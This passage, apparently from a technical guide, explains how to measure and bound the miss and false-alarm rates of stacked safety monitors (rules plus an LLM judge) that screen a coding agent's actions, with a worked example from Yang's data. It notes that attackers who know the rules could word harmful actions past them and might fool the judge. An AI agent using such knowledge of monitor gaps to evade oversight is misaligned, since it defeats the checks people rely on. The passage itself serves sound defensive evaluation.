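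A developer can fix this by sending B a random sample of the traffic that A passed, without letting B's verdict affect the user, and having people label the sample. If the sample is 1% of that traffic, each case in it stands for 100. The developer can also sample more heavily from requests that scored just below A's threshold, as long as each case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection.

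People also have to label some of the cases that neither layer flagged, or shared misses will stay hidden. Labeling these cases works well for measuring false alarms, because nearly all unflagged traffic is harmless. But harmful requests are so rare in that traffic that even a large sample may contain only one or two, so to measure shared misses the developer also needs to run known harmful cases through both layers. Those cases can't all come from A's past flags, because A would catch nearly all of them and the test would show almost no shared misses.

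### How many harmful cases are enough?

If the layers' joint miss rate is r, the chance of no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a test with no joint misses supports only the claim that r is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

In one of Yang's collections, the rules and each judge had no joint misses in 129 harmful actions, but this result is still compatible with a joint miss rate of 2.3%. The next table shows how many cases a developer needs to support stronger claims, and how quickly that number grows if a few joint misses turn up.

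| Claim about the joint miss rate | Cases needed with no joint misses | With one | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |

The test cases have to be independent, so 30,000 rewordings of 300 prompts are not enough. Littlewood and Rushby also consider one failure in 10,000 to be about the limit of what testing can feasibly show for conventional software. None of these figures accounts for an attacker who searches for the remaining failures.

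A developer can save effort by running the second layer only on the first layer's misses, which helps a lot if the second layer is a human. Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that A misses at most 1% of harmful cases. B then catches all of 300 typical cases that A missed, so we can also be 95% confident that B misses at most 1% of A's misses. Littlewood and Rushby's rule for combining such results is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which gives a joint miss rate of at most 0.01% with 90% confidence. The layers don't have to be independent, because B's rate is measured on A's misses, but the 300 cases must be representative of those misses. Collecting 300 misses from a layer that misses 1% still takes about 30,000 harmful cases, unless the developer has another source of misses.

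### Arguing from limits

A developer with too few cases to measure how much the layers' errors overlap can still use each layer's own error rates to limit how often the stack fails. An OR stack, which flags an input if any layer does, misses no more than the layer that misses least, and raises no more false alarms than its layers do in total. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend varying the unknown correlation across its whole possible range to see how much the result changes.

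Sometimes the correlation won't matter. Suppose two layers under the OR rule miss 4% and 10% of harmful cases. If the developer has to show that the stack misses less than 5%, the better layer is enough by itself. If the requirement is 1%, the argument works only if phi is below about 0.10, so the developer needs to measure phi. Until then, the cautious course is to claim a 4% miss rate for the stack, much as plants assume a 10% chance of failure for a relief valve that someone could have blocked.

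### A worked argument

Yang's data support a short argument about a real pair of layers. In this example, the rule set and the Opus judge both check every action a coding agent proposes. The stack stops an action if either layer blocks it or asks for human review, and no human is available to release stopped actions.

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Structure | OR rule, with escalations counted as stops |
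| Solo miss rates | Rules 13.4%, judge 10.5% (560 harmful actions) |
| Joint misses, measured | 7 of 560, or 1.25% |
| Joint misses by collection | 0 of 129, 6 of 344, and 1 of 87 |
| Solo false alarms | Rules 17 of 246, judge 16 of 379 |
| Overlap of false alarms | Bounded, not measured |
| **Stack's miss rate** | **0.5% to 2.6%** (95% confidence) |
| **Stack's false-alarm rate** | **6.9% to 13.4%** of the 246 harmless actions |

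The miss rate comes from counting the actions that both layers missed, and it doesn't assume that the layers are independent. Both layers read the original action and neither alters it, so the full stack would miss the same actions in this set. The count doesn't cover what the agent would try next after being blocked.

The false-alarm counts for the judge and the rules cover different sets of actions. The judge raised 16 false alarms on 379 harmless actions, and the rules raised 17 on 246 of those actions. On those 246, the combined total could be anywhere from 17, if the judge adds none, to 33, if all 16 of the judge's false alarms fall there and none overlap with the rules'. This range doesn't include sampling error. Some of the harmless actions were deliberately hard, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower.

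The breakdown by collection weakens the argument for some users. The last collection covers cloud services and similar areas, where the rules alone missed more than half of the harmful actions. One joint miss in 87 is compatible with a joint miss rate of about 5%, so a company whose agents mostly manage cloud servers shouldn't quote 2.6%. The judge was also a mixture of two versions of Opus, so a developer would have to repeat the test with the version in use.

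The argument depends most on the assumption that the agent's harmful actions will resemble the tested ones. Yang points out that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action so that it gets past all 174 of them. The stack would then miss whatever the judge misses, which was 10.5% in the test. If the attacker can also mislead the judge, the data give no upper limit on the stack's miss rate.
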